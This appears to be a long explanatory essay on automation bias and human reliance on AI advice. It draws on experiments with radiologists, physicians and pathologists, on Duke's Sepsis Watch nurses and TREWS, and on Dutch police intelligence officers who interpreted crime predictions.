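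Attitudes to AI had a similar double effect. Beck and colleagues had surveyed 1,230 of the participants on these attitudes a week or more earlier. The sceptics overlooked fewer errors and were more accurate overall, but they also changed more figures that were already right. Their advantage may depend on the test, in which four of the seven scored figures were wrong. If the system were nearly always right, sceptics would have few errors to catch and many correct figures to change by mistake.

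A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants also did not clearly improve accuracy, and it made no clear difference whether the first three figures were all right or all wrong. The second result seems to conflict with the MBA experiment, where participants lost trust after seeing errors. But those participants learned each student's true result, while people checking the emissions figures had to spot the errors themselves.

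Participants caught 82 percent of the figures with mistyped digits, but only 31 percent of those that broke a reporting rule. Everyone saw the AI's suggestions, so we cannot tell from the experiment how many of these errors people would have made without them. Some participants probably accepted a wrong figure because they did not understand the rule, and reminding them to be vigilant would not have helped. Doctors who check an AI's diagnosis can face the same difficulty.

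### Aversion and automation bias in the same person

Nobody can both accept and reject the same recommendation, so a single decision cannot involve both overreliance and underreliance. Over many decisions, the two errors still partly trade off, because anything that makes people more willing to dispute a system, such as scepticism or an easy way to object, tends to reduce overreliance and increase underreliance. But someone who cannot tell good advice from bad, like Ben in the earlier example, will often make both errors.

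Low trust does not protect people from automation bias either. The flight students thought the aid was much less reliable than it was, but still followed two-thirds of its wrong instructions because they were operating a joystick and had little time to act on their doubts. In the MBA experiment, people had seen the model's errors and could calmly decide whether to bet on it. The same person might well reject the model in the laboratory and follow the aid in the simulator, although nobody in these experiments did both tasks.

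A pilot could therefore argue against installing a new warning system and, a month after it arrives, stop checking the gauges it monitors. Proving that the system is more reliable than the pilot thinks would answer the objection, but it could also lead the pilot to check the gauges even less. In the flight task, the students who thought the aid gave the fewest wrong instructions made the most errors.

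## Doctors who receive wrong advice from AI

Some radiologists who screen for breast cancer now see an AI system's suggestion beside each X-ray image. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested what happens when the suggestion is wrong. They asked 27 radiologists to sort 50 mammograms into BI-RADS categories, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. The radiologists believed that an AI system had suggested a category for each mammogram, but the researchers had made the suggestions up. The first ten were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

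| Radiologists | Number | Correct ratings when the advice was right | Correct ratings when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The table compares the same radiologists' accuracy on mammograms that came with right advice and on others that came with wrong advice. Nobody rated the images without advice, so the 60-point drop among inexperienced radiologists includes any gain from right advice as well as any harm from wrong advice. For example, if they would have rated 60 percent correctly by themselves, right advice raised their accuracy by 20 points and wrong advice lowered it by 40. The 12 mammograms with wrong advice may also have been harder than the other 28, though that could hardly explain such a large gap.

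The very experienced radiologists had worked for more than 15 years on average, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). Because there were only five of them, their true average accuracy when the AI's advice was wrong could plausibly lie anywhere from 34 to 57 percent. For the inexperienced group, the range is 10 to 29 percent. Experience therefore seems to have helped, but the very experienced radiologists still got more than half of these cases wrong.

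### Missed cancers and false alarms

A later experiment adds a comparison with unaided reading. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes how Yan Chen's team had ten readers judge 60 cases without AI, and again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. The tool marked suspicious areas, and the researchers did not plant its errors.

For the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the median share that readers caught fell from 71 percent without the AI to 39 percent with it. These are omission errors like those of the flight students. But readers correctly cleared more of the 14 healthy cases that the AI wrongly flagged, 39 percent with the AI compared with 21 percent without it. The tool gave each mark a suspicion score from 0 to 100, and a low score may have reassured them. In one healthy case with no score above 35, six of the ten readers marked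 a suspicious area when working alone, and two did so with the AI.

Eye tracking showed that readers also looked a little less closely at the cancers the AI had missed, with 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47. This change was small compared with the 32-point drop in detection, so some readers may have looked at the tumour and dismissed it because the AI had not marked it.

Experience protected readers against the AI's false alarms in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a study of nine readers who looked for bulging arteries in brain scans. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable without AI, but only 7 of 30 when the AI had raised a false alarm. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable both times.

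Skill protects doctors less well when a detection system misses a cancer than when it marks one falsely, because an expert can inspect a false mark and reject it. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) cites a study by Povyakalo and colleagues in which an older kind of computer-aided detection raised the share of cancers caught by 1.6 percentage points among the least discriminating readers and lowered it by 14.5 points among the six most discriminating.

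### ChatGPT's suggestions in written cases

Language models give doctors a diagnosis and an argument for it, which might make errors easier to spot or more persuasive. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that researchers at Lahore University of Management Sciences ran in 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All the physicians had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers.

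Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's suggestions, and could also use conventional diagnostic resources. Half the physicians received the suggestions unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had put errors into the suggestions for three of the six cases. About 70 percent of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

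Three doctors scored the physicians' reasoning without knowing which group each answer came from. The scores covered the physicians' lists of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the next steps.

| Outcome | Unaltered suggestions | Errors in three suggestions | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
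| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

The 14-point difference is an average over six cases, only three of which contained errors. If the groups did equally well on the other three, the errors lowered scores on the affected cases by about 28 points. If the errors could mislead only the 70 percent of physicians who consulted ChatGPT, scores in that group fell by about 40 points on those cases. This estimate is rough because physicians may have consulted ChatGPT more on some cases than on others.

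This trial allows a firmer comparison than the mammography experiment because both groups diagnosed the same cases and chance decided who saw the errors. But it too compares wrong advice with right advice, so part of the difference arises because the group that saw errors missed the help of correct advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice made them less accurate than they were with no AI advice.

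### A traffic light for doubtful advice

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), from the same university, then tested a warning signal in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians with AI training assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious errors. This time both groups received the faulty recommendations, but one group also saw two pieces of information about how much to trust ChatGPT. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

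The first piece of information was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, shown at the top of the panel. The second was a coloured light that rated the particular recommendation. According to the trial's registration at ClinicalTrials.Veeva, the software averages confidence ratings for the recommendation from three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1). The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it is above that but below 100 percent, and green only at 100 percent.

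Suppose ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 90 percent. Confidence ratings of 95, 85 and 60 average 80, so the light is red. Ratings of 95, 94 and 93 average 94, and the light is orange.

The light can be wrong. If all three models make the same mistake, a wrong recommendation gets an orange or even a green light, and the physician has less reason to check it. If the models' confidence is too low, a sound recommendation gets a red light, and the physician may reject it. The 7.6 points are an average over all six cases, so they include any harm from misleading lights but do not measure it separately. It is also unclear whether the light or the accuracy figure helped more, because the same physicians saw both.

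The light probably performs better on planted errors than it would on real ones in a clinic, because GPT-5.1 is one of the three models that check ChatGPT-5.1's advice. GPT-5.1 may well flag an error inserted by a researcher, since it would not have made that claim itself, but it is less likely to flag its own mistakes.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) examines what physicians do when a sign of reliability misleads them. In the study, 46 physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each answer, they saw the answer given by CORA, an AI system that searches medical texts and cites the passages it used. They judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer, and could then change their own.

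Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and gave up 23 right ones. The citations mattered most when the physician was right and CORA was wrong. When no cited passage seemed to support CORA's answer, physicians kept their own in 23 of 25 cases (92 percent). When at least one passage seemed to support it, they kept their own in only 8 of 23 (35 percent). No passage can truly support a wrong answer, but many of those cited were on the right topic without proving CORA's answer.

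These numbers are small, and the researchers did not control which citations looked convincing, so physicians who already partly believed CORA may have been more likely to see support in a passage. Still, the 57-point gap suggests that a misleading sign of support could leave a physician worse off than no sign at all.

### Automation bias and anchoring in pathology

A doctor can also move part of the way towards a wrong answer. Psychologists call this anchoring when the first information a person sees, such as a number on a screen, influences their judgement too much. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) measured both anchoring and automation bias in one experiment. Twenty-eight pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, then did so again at least two weeks later with predictions from a working AI. The AI was highly accurate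 on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

The researchers scored an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25 percent as the true figure, because one form of DNA sequencing needs that share of tumour cells. They counted automation bias only when an expert changed a correct estimate to an incorrect one after seeing a prediction on the wrong side of 25 percent. They measured anchoring by how far the experts' second estimates moved with the AI's predictions, whether those were accurate or not.

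Suppose the true figure is 20 percent and an expert first estimates 18. The AI predicts 30, and the expert moves 44 percent of the way, to about 23. That is anchoring, but the estimate is still on the correct side of the threshold. If the AI predicts 40 instead, the expert moves to about 28, which is on the wrong side and so also counts as automation bias.

Automation bias occurred in 38 of 560 assessments, or 7 percent. The 560 include assessments in which the AI was right, so the chance of following a wrong prediction must be higher. In 29 other assessments, the AI led an expert from the wrong side of the threshold to the correct one. Anchoring was more widespread. Each 10-point increase in the AI's prediction was associated with a 4.4-point increase in the expert's second estimate, after accounting for the first. This effect was weaker but still present when the AI's prediction was worse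 than the expert's own.

The AI made experts' estimates more accurate on average, reducing the typical error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when they had no time limit. But it moved their estimates across the 25 percent threshold in the wrong direction more often than in the right one. The AI would therefore help a laboratory that needs the percentage, but might not help one that only needs to know whether a sample exceeds the threshold.

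Both measures probably overstate the AI's influence, because nobody repeated the task without it. An expert who says 24 percent one day may say 27 two weeks later for no particular reason. Even if the experts had ignored the AI's predictions, their second estimates would have resembled them to some extent, since both follow the true figure. Giving nearly half the weight to a second opinion is often sensible, but it becomes a problem when the expert cannot give less weight to a bad one.

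For half of the images, the experts had only ten seconds. They relied on the AI more under this time pressure, averaging 0.54 instead of 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1. Automation bias occurred in 19 cases in each condition. In those cases, the experts' estimates were further from the truth under time pressure (27.8 points against 19.4), but with so few cases the difference could easily be due to chance.

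Wrong advice from a human may mislead doctors as much as wrong advice from AI. Roy and colleagues cite an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but some of it was labelled as coming from AI. Inaccurate advice made clinicians less accurate whichever label it had. Part of what researchers call automation bias in doctors may therefore be a general difficulty in disregarding wrong advice.

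### Training, explanations and deciding first

All the physicians in both Lahore trials had AI training, so neither trial can show how much the training helped. The 2025 trial does show that doctors were still quite susceptible to wrong AI advice after 20 hours of training. Teaching the flight students about automation bias reduced how often they followed wrong instructions but not how often they missed unannounced events. If doctors respond similarly, training would do little to help them catch cancers that an AI fails to mark.

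*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance on AI only when checking its answer took less effort than solving the problem unaided. A radiologist can check a marked spot on a scan in seconds. But a physician checking CORA's citations properly had to work out whether a passage proved the answer or only concerned the same disease, which may take as much knowledge as answering the question.

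A third remedy is to have doctors commit to a judgement before they see the AI's. *AI Watchdog* reports that, for single decisions, measures of this kind have reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations have. But in a study of 373 people who assessed the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, three such measures failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations.

In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), specialists who made their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's corrected between 35 and 47 percent of their errors, but sometimes dropped a right diagnosis for a wrong suggestion. Chanda and colleagues' physicians also answered before seeing the AI's advice, and still gave up 17 of the 48 right answers that CORA contradicted. That study had no group that saw the advice first, so it cannot show whether the order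 made a difference.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) compared the two orders directly. The results in *From Tool to Teammate* are scores for diagnostic reasoning.

| How clinicians worked | Average score |
|---|---|
| Conventional resources only | 75% |
| Own judgement first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The 3-point difference between the two orders was not statistically significant. But clinicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that most affect a patient's care. The AI scored 87 percent alone, so most of its advice was worth taking, and clinicians who had already made up their minds may have taken less of it.

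Deciding before seeing the AI's advice helps doctors keep a right answer when the advice is wrong, but it can also lead them to keep a wrong answer when the advice is right. It therefore suits tasks where the doctor is usually right and the AI's errors are dangerous, but not tasks where the AI is much more accurate than the doctor. The traffic light is meant to avoid this trade-off by making doctors more sceptical only of doubtful advice, but it has to identify that advice correctly.

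### Planted errors and ordinary practice

Researchers plant errors in AI advice because real errors are too rare to study easily. If an AI is wrong in 5 percent of cases, a radiologist would have to read 240 mammograms to see 12 errors, the number that Dratsch and colleagues included among 40 mammograms. Planting errors also lets researchers give two groups different advice on the same case, as in the 2025 Lahore trial, so they can be confident that the advice caused any difference between the groups.

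However, the average result of such an experiment depends on how many errors the researchers chose to include. The table below uses the radiologists' responses to right and wrong advice that Dratsch and colleagues measured, and varies only the share of wrong suggestions.

| Wrong suggestions | Correct ratings, inexperienced | Correct ratings, very experienced |
|---|---|---|
| 30% (as in the experiment) | 61.7% | 71.3% |
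| 10% | 73.7% | 78.6% |
| 5% | 76.7% | 80.5% |

If inexperienced radiologists working alone would rate 70 percent of mammograms correctly, an AI that is wrong 30 percent of the time would make them less accurate, but one that is wrong less than about 16 percent of the time would make them more accurate. The same response to the AI's advice can therefore be harmful in the experiment and beneficial in a clinic where the AI makes fewer errors.

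Doctors would probably check an AI's suggestions less if it were almost always right, as research has found people do with other kinds of automation. Suppose radiologists follow 60 percent of wrong suggestions when 300 in 1,000 are wrong, and 90 percent when only 50 are. The number of mistakes falls from 180 to 45, but when the AI is wrong about a patient, the doctor is less likely to notice.

Written cases also differ from practice because they supply the facts, whereas a doctor in a clinic has to decide what to ask and which tests to order, and may stop looking once the AI has named a disease. But the doctor in a clinic can also order another test, ask a colleague or see the patient again, any of which may reveal the error. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised studies of language models in diagnosis have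 used fixed written cases or structured tasks, not conversations in which the facts emerge gradually.

Chanda and colleagues' study also used written questions, but CORA's errors were real. Physicians accepted CORA's answer in 64.3 percent of cases where it was right and they were wrong, and rejected it in 64.6 percent of cases where it was wrong and they were right. They gained overall because the first kind of case arose 171 times and the second only 48. If those counts had been reversed and the rates had stayed the same, physicians would have corrected about 31 wrong answers and abandoned about 61 right ones.

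## Hospital nurses who passed on the alerts of Sepsis Watch

The doctors in those experiments read the AI's advice themselves. At Duke University Hospital in North Carolina, a nurse instead phoned emergency doctors when a deep-learning system called Sepsis Watch gave one of their patients a high risk score.

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that can lead to organ failure and death, often within hours. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish (2018) explains in *The Stakes of Uncertainty* that no single test confirms it and that laboratory results can take a day or more. After diagnosis, doctors mostly follow a standard "bundle" of steps, including blood cultures, a lactate test and antibiotics within three hours. During Duke's six-month baseline period, 51 percent of emergency patients with sepsis received all three in time, and 8.9 percent died in hospital.

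Every hour, the Sepsis Watch model estimated how likely each adult patient was to meet the hospital's criteria for sepsis within the next four hours. A separate set of rules checked every five minutes whether each patient already met those criteria. Patients who did appeared on a black card, and those with a risk score above 60 percent appeared on a red one. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019) reports that only 20 percent of alerts at that threshold were correct, so a score of 60 percent did not mean a 60 percent chance of sepsis. About 14 black cards and seven red ones appeared on an average day, and only one or two of the red cards would have been correct.

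### Why the alerts went to nurses

Duke had already tried automatic warnings. A pop-up in the electronic record appeared more than 100 times a day for some patients, and staff cancelled 86 percent of the notifications. According to *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020), the designers concluded that they shouldn't send more alerts to people who were already tired of them. They chose to alert the rapid response nurses instead, who have critical-care experience and attend to patients throughout the hospital.

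One nurse per 12-hour shift carried a tablet with the application while also doing other work. The designers set the threshold for a red card so that this nurse would receive at most about four high-risk alerts an hour. The nurse was not allowed to diagnose or treat sepsis. The attending physician, the senior doctor responsible for the patient, made those decisions.

### One alert from start to finish

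*Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (Sandhu, 2020) quotes a nurse's example of a typical call, about a "Mr Wallace" with a cough. Together with the hospital's procedure, the example shows how nurses passed on an alert.

Sepsis Watch recalculates Mr Wallace's risk from the vital signs, test results and medicines in his record. When his score passes 60 percent, his card turns red. The nurse reads in his record why he came in and what the emergency staff have written, and sees that the doctor has already ordered a lactate test and antibiotics. The nurse then phones the doctor, asks how they are, and says that Mr Wallace has come up as high risk. The nurse mentions his cough and the treatment so far, then asks whether the doctor is considering sepsis.

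If the doctor says no, the nurse moves Mr Wallace to a list of screened patients. If the doctor says yes, Mr Wallace goes on a treatment list, which shows which steps of the bundle he has received. The nurse watches that list, follows up with the bedside nurse about missing steps, and leaves a note for the doctors who will take over his care.

The designers had not planned for nurses to read a patient's record before calling the doctor. Nurses started doing this to prepare for doctors' questions, and one called it "due diligence". It gave them specifics to discuss with the doctor beyond the risk score, such as that a man with a cough had received antibiotics but no blood culture. Nurses also grouped calls about patients in the same part of the department, avoided calling just before a shift change, and asked whether it was a good time to talk.

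Doctors often wanted to know why the system had flagged a patient. Dina Sarro, who co-led the nurses, told WIRED that she had no good answer, because the alert came from an algorithm (*AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*). The designers had not built in explanations, partly because sepsis is treated in much the same way whatever its cause. The nurses could therefore tell doctors what worried them in a patient's record, but not whether the model had responded to the same things.

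Where explanations of Sepsis Watch were lacking, some staff came up with their own. One nurse wrongly believed that the system searched records for keywords. A doctor told colleagues to trust it because it was probably smarter than clinicians. Duke changed its training and documentation after learning of such problems.

### Repair work

Elish and Elizabeth Anne Watkins studied the introduction of Sepsis Watch for the research institute Data & Society. They call the nurses' work "repair work" because a new system breaks existing routines and relationships, which somebody has to mend before the system can work as intended. At Duke, nurses now prompted doctors about a diagnosis, which reversed the usual hierarchy. They also had to call doctors they hardly knew to discuss patients they had never seen. Part of the repair was emotional labour, such as judging a doctor's mood and staying polite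 when the doctor was annoyed. Elish and Watkins argue that this work often goes unnoticed while the people who build the model get the credit.

They consider the nurses' work crucial to the adoption of Sepsis Watch. That is plausible, but nobody ran the system without the nurses. The failure of the old pop-ups doesn't prove that the nurses made the difference, because Sepsis Watch also had a different model, fewer alerts and far more preparation. Duke's staff spent about 8,000 hours on the project, and in the last month before launch they spent nearly a dozen hours a week building relationships between the teams.

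In *Repairing Innovation*, a summary of Elish and Watkins's report, Royer (2020) writes that they also wondered what had caused any improvement in care. The phone calls may have helped by keeping sepsis on doctors' minds, regardless of the alerts' quality.

### Nurses' and doctors' opinions

Between January and April 2019, Sandhu interviewed eight of the nurses and seven emergency doctors. The nurses thought Sepsis Watch was more accurate than earlier warning tools, but the doctors trusted it less. One doctor said that at least two patients had gone to intensive care without any call, and that many false alarms were for people with chronic lung disease.

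Another doctor complained that ordering blood cultures seemed to set off a call an hour later. This could well happen, because the model's inputs include tests and treatments that doctors order when they suspect sepsis. The doctor then gets a call about a suspicion they already had. Doctors also felt they were already good at spotting sepsis, and that the system would be more useful to trainees or to hospitals with fewer resources.

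The calls interrupted doctors, who then had to find the junior doctors and bedside nurses to pass the message on. After the interviews, Duke stopped requiring a call when the doctor had clearly ruled out sepsis or started treatment.

Sepsis Watch gave the nurses extra work but also a new specialism, which they took pride in. One preferred it to the physical work of turning and cleaning patients. But the role gave them little new authority. One nurse said she would not argue with a doctor who was not worried, because the doctor had seen the patient and she had only seen a screen. Another thought that urging antibiotics on a doctor who did not know her would be badly received. Early on, some doctors asked whether the calls could expose them to malpractice suits if they decided not to treat.

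The interviews cannot show how common these views were. Participation was voluntary, and three of the eight nurses had helped develop the system, compared with only one of the seven doctors. This may partly explain why the nurses were more enthusiastic. Sandhu did not measure how much time the calls took.

### Whether doctors hear an alert, believe it and are right to

A mediator can affect whether a doctor notices an alert, whether the doctor believes it, and whether the doctor is right to believe it. The interviews most clearly support an effect on attention. Doctors said they often ignored pop-ups, while a call from a person got their attention immediately. Even those who doubted a prediction said they watched the patient more closely or ordered tests sooner. But a mediator can also delay an alert. Some nurses waited for more results to appear in the record before they felt confident enough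 to call, which gave doctors less advance warning.

The nurses used their professional credibility to make the alerts believable. A doctor who acts on a nurse's call may therefore be trusting the nurse's judgement and not the model. Such trust is limited when the two are strangers. Nurses and emergency doctors had little contact before Sepsis Watch, and the nurses thought it would have been easier to speak freely if they had worked side by side.

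It is much less clear whether doctors were right to believe the alerts. If they had treated every patient with a red card, they would have been wrong five or six times a day. A nurse could reduce that number by recognising false alarms. Unlike the co-pilots in the flight experiment, the nurses had some information that the model did not use, because they read the staff's written notes. But they had instructions to call about every red or black card, so they could not filter or alter the predictions as some Dutch police officers did.

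The nurses also read the record partly to defend the alert. Many seriously ill patients have something in their records that is consistent with an infection, so a nurse looking for evidence to support an alert will often find some, which may make a false alarm more convincing. Sendak and colleagues think staff may have trusted the model too much at first and adjusted later, but they give no figures.

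A persuasive mediator could do harm if the model is poor. TechTarget's *Epic's pediatric sepsis model misses two-thirds of ED cases* describes a pediatric system that caught 36 percent of sepsis cases, and only 3 percent of its alerts were correct. A nurse who got doctors to give those alerts their full attention would bring them about 32 false alarms for every real case.

### TREWS, a system without a go-between

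Researchers at Johns Hopkins University built the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which alerts doctors and nurses directly through the patient's electronic record. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 20 clinicians who used it at a 285-bed hospital. They used it even though none fully understood the model and some wrongly thought that it only checked measurements against fixed limits.

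Clinicians' trust in TREWS came from seeing how it behaved with different patients, from studies of its accuracy, and from the recommendations of colleagues and department heads. Those who recommended it also lent it their credibility but, like the respected colleagues at Tapestry, they vouched for the whole system instead of each alert.

At clinicians' request, TREWS also waited for a sign of organ dysfunction before it alerted anyone, so that a doctor could check the alert by examining the patient. This shortened the warning time. Sepsis Watch could flag patients who still looked well, and one of its nurses said that doctors were reluctant to treat someone with stable vital signs. The nurse then had to give doctors the reassurance that TREWS's users could get by examining the patient.

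TREWS generated 31,591 alerts at five hospitals over two years. Clinicians entered an assessment for 89 percent of them and confirmed sepsis in 38 percent of the cases they assessed. Henry and colleagues say that staff typically respond to only 6 to 45 percent of a system's alerts unless the hospital employs people specifically for that purpose. A hospital can therefore get clinicians to consider alerts without a mediator, although an assessment does not show that they followed the alert. Duke may still have needed its nurses, because its alerts came earlier and were harder to verify than those from TREWS.

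Some TREWS users worried about overreliance. One had already seen colleagues let a tool tell them what to do and stop assessing patients themselves.

### Effects on patients

Duke University registered a trial comparing care before and after the November 2018 launch, with completion of the treatment bundle as its main outcome. The registry entry, *Implementation and Evaluations of Sepsis Watch*, lists the trial as completed. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation says compliance with the official three-hour bundle has doubled since the launch. This must be a stricter measure than the three steps above, because 51 percent of patients already received those, and that rate could not double.

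More complete treatment does not necessarily mean fewer deaths. *The Effect of Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Management Bundle (SEP-1) Compliance* (Ford, 2025) reviewed 17 studies and found no moderate or strong evidence that following the official bundle was associated with lower mortality. *How Human Collaboration Helped An AI Tool To Fight Hospital Deaths Succeed* (Low, October 2020) reposted a magazine article stating that Sepsis Watch had dramatically reduced deaths. However, the same article said the trial's results were not expected until 2021, and the account that Sendak and colleagues published in July 2020 contained no outcome data.

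Evidence on other sepsis systems is mixed. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, studied 6,217 patients before and after two emergency departments in San Diego began showing a model's alerts to nurses. Mortality fell by 1.9 percentage points, according to Fortune's *1 in 3 Americans who die in hospital had sepsis* (2024). In a randomised trial, *Effect of Automated Real-Time Feedback on Early-Sepsis Care*, paging alerts raised the share of patients who received the full bundle from 17.1 to 22.7 percent, but 8.4 percent died with the alerts and 8.3 percent without them. The trial had 1,377 patients, too few to rule out a benefit as large as San Diego's, and the true effect on mortality could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of about 3 points to a rise of about 3.

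Duke extended Sepsis Watch to its two community hospitals in 2019 and licensed the model to a startup, Cohere Med. *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* describes a later test of the model on 205,005 visits to four emergency departments at another health system, Summa Health. TREWS has gone further commercially. In May 2026 its successor, sold by Bayesian Health (2026), became the first continuous AI sepsis monitor cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration. HealthDay's *FDA Approves AI Sepsis Tool That Detects Infection Hours Earlier Than Doctors* (2026) reports that Johns Hopkins credits the tool with nearly 20 percent fewer deaths.

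Elish's observations and Sandhu's interviews revealed things that outcome figures would have missed, such as the nurses' unplanned reading of records and the staff's false beliefs about the model. But the observations and interviews cannot show how many patients received better care because a nurse called. Duke's comparison of care before and after the launch cannot isolate the nurses' effect either, because Duke introduced the model, the calls and the training together.

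Researchers could separate the effect of the model from that of the nurses' calls by assigning some hospitals to nurse calls based on the model, others to pop-ups from the same model, and others to nurse calls based on a simple checklist. If the checklist calls worked as well as the model-based ones, that would support Elish and Watkins's suspicion that the reminders mattered more than the alerts. Sendak and colleagues considered randomising within Duke but feared that the small group of trained nurses would carry their new habits over to the comparison patients. They suggested a later trial that randomises whole sites instead.

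## Dutch police officers who interpreted crime predictions

In the Netherlands, police staff known as intelligence officers turned an algorithm's crime predictions into advice for their colleagues. Like the nurses at Duke, they did repair work, but they also changed the predictions they passed on. The nurses had to call about every red or black card, while the intelligence officers could leave predictions out, add to them and eventually replace them.

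### The Crime Anticipation System

The Dutch police first used the Crime Anticipation System (CAS) in one district in 2013, and more than 90 stations had it by the end of 2017. Its developer, a police data scientist who had worked in marketing, was inspired by the American system PredPol. Waardenburg, Sergeeva and Huysman (2018), who call it the "Criminal Anticipation System" in *Hotspots and blind spots*, describe it as a logistic regression, a statistical model that converts a weighted sum of factors into a probability. Some of its 50 variables described the area, such as family income and the distance to the nearest known burglar, and others described crimes in and around it over the previous three years.

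CAS divided the map into squares of 125 by 125 metres and the day into blocks of four hours. Squares with a high enough predicted risk appeared in colour, and darker colours meant higher risk. Rienks and Schuilenburg (2020) call this predictive mapping, as distinct from predictive identification, which estimates whether a particular person will commit a crime or become a victim of one.

Waardenburg (2021), in *Behind the scenes of artificial intelligence*, explains how the model learned. The data scientists looked at each square every two weeks over three years, giving 76 rows of data per square. Each row contained 47 predictive variables by her count, 19 about the population and 28 about crime, and recorded whether a particular crime, such as burglary, happened in the next two weeks. The model learned which weights best linked the variables to the crimes and made new predictions every week.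 The police left out data about individuals to prevent profiling.

Managers hoped that CAS would help them plan shifts, replace gut feeling and prevent crime. But they had seen staff ignore new technology before, and the lead developer thought that police officers were "very eager to act and not very eager to think". They therefore wanted someone to explain the predictions.

The police chose information officers, who looked things up in police databases for managers and detectives, to interpret the predictions. The job had low status, and some colleagues saw it as a refuge for officers with back problems. In 2013 the police renamed them intelligence officers and asked them to interpret information as well as collect it.

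Researchers who study organisations call such people knowledge brokers. They put one group's knowledge into terms that another group can use, which normally requires understanding both groups. Waardenburg wanted to know what brokers do when they can't understand how an algorithm produced its predictions.

### Two and a half years with the intelligence officers

Waardenburg studied the police in a large city, who had four stations and more than 700 full-time staff. The 2018 paper covers 23 months of fieldwork, including 410 hours of observation, 90 briefings and 18 formal interviews. Only three of the interviews were with intelligence officers, so the paper depends heavily on her observations. Her dissertation extends the fieldwork to 31 months, from October 2016 to April 2019, and raises the number of interviews to 33, eight of them with intelligence officers.

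She sat beside the intelligence officers, searched databases for them and taught new colleagues to use CAS. This let her see choices that nobody wrote down, but it also made her part of the department whose influence she was describing. The department already used CAS when she arrived, so she reconstructed some of the early history from interviews.

*In the land of the blind, the one-eyed man is king* (Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva, 2022) divides the intelligence officers' work into three successive roles: messenger, interpreter and curator.

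As messengers, the intelligence officers passed on all the predictions. Managers did not consult the CAS map themselves but wanted a weekly overview. For each overview, an intelligence officer clicked through 42 four-hour blocks for each of four types of crime, 168 selections in all, and typed the predictions into a Word document. The average list contained 28 time blocks and 56 areas. The intelligence officers were afraid to leave out a prediction that might come true, and they assumed that managers knew what lay behind the predictions. But managers found the list too long and too vague to use.

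As interpreters, the intelligence officers chose which predictions to give managers and explained them. They asked patrol officers what a prediction might mean on the street, and learned that managers wanted short, concrete advice. They cut the list to five time blocks and two areas, so managers no longer saw about 96 percent of the areas that CAS had marked. They removed burglary predictions if there had been no burglaries the week before. They added possible explanations to the predictions they kept, such as outdated locks or a nearby rehabilitation centre for former prisoners.

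The intelligence officers considered more than accuracy when choosing which predictions to use. In November 2017, an officer called Louisa (all names are pseudonyms) had to choose where patrols should look out for burglars. CAS had marked two places that came up regularly and two that otherwise never did. She and her colleague Ben chose the two unfamiliar places because they thought patrol officers would find them more interesting and take them more seriously.

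In June 2018 CAS predicted a high level of nuisance. Louisa searched the police databases for a suspect who might be linked to it and manually added him to the briefing slide. Several patrol officers objected that he was a much tougher criminal and that it was ridiculous to watch him merely for nuisance. The commander replied that the information came from the intelligence department, so there would "surely be a reasonable link", and the officers dropped the matter. Louisa had turned a prediction of only a place and a time into a specific suspect.

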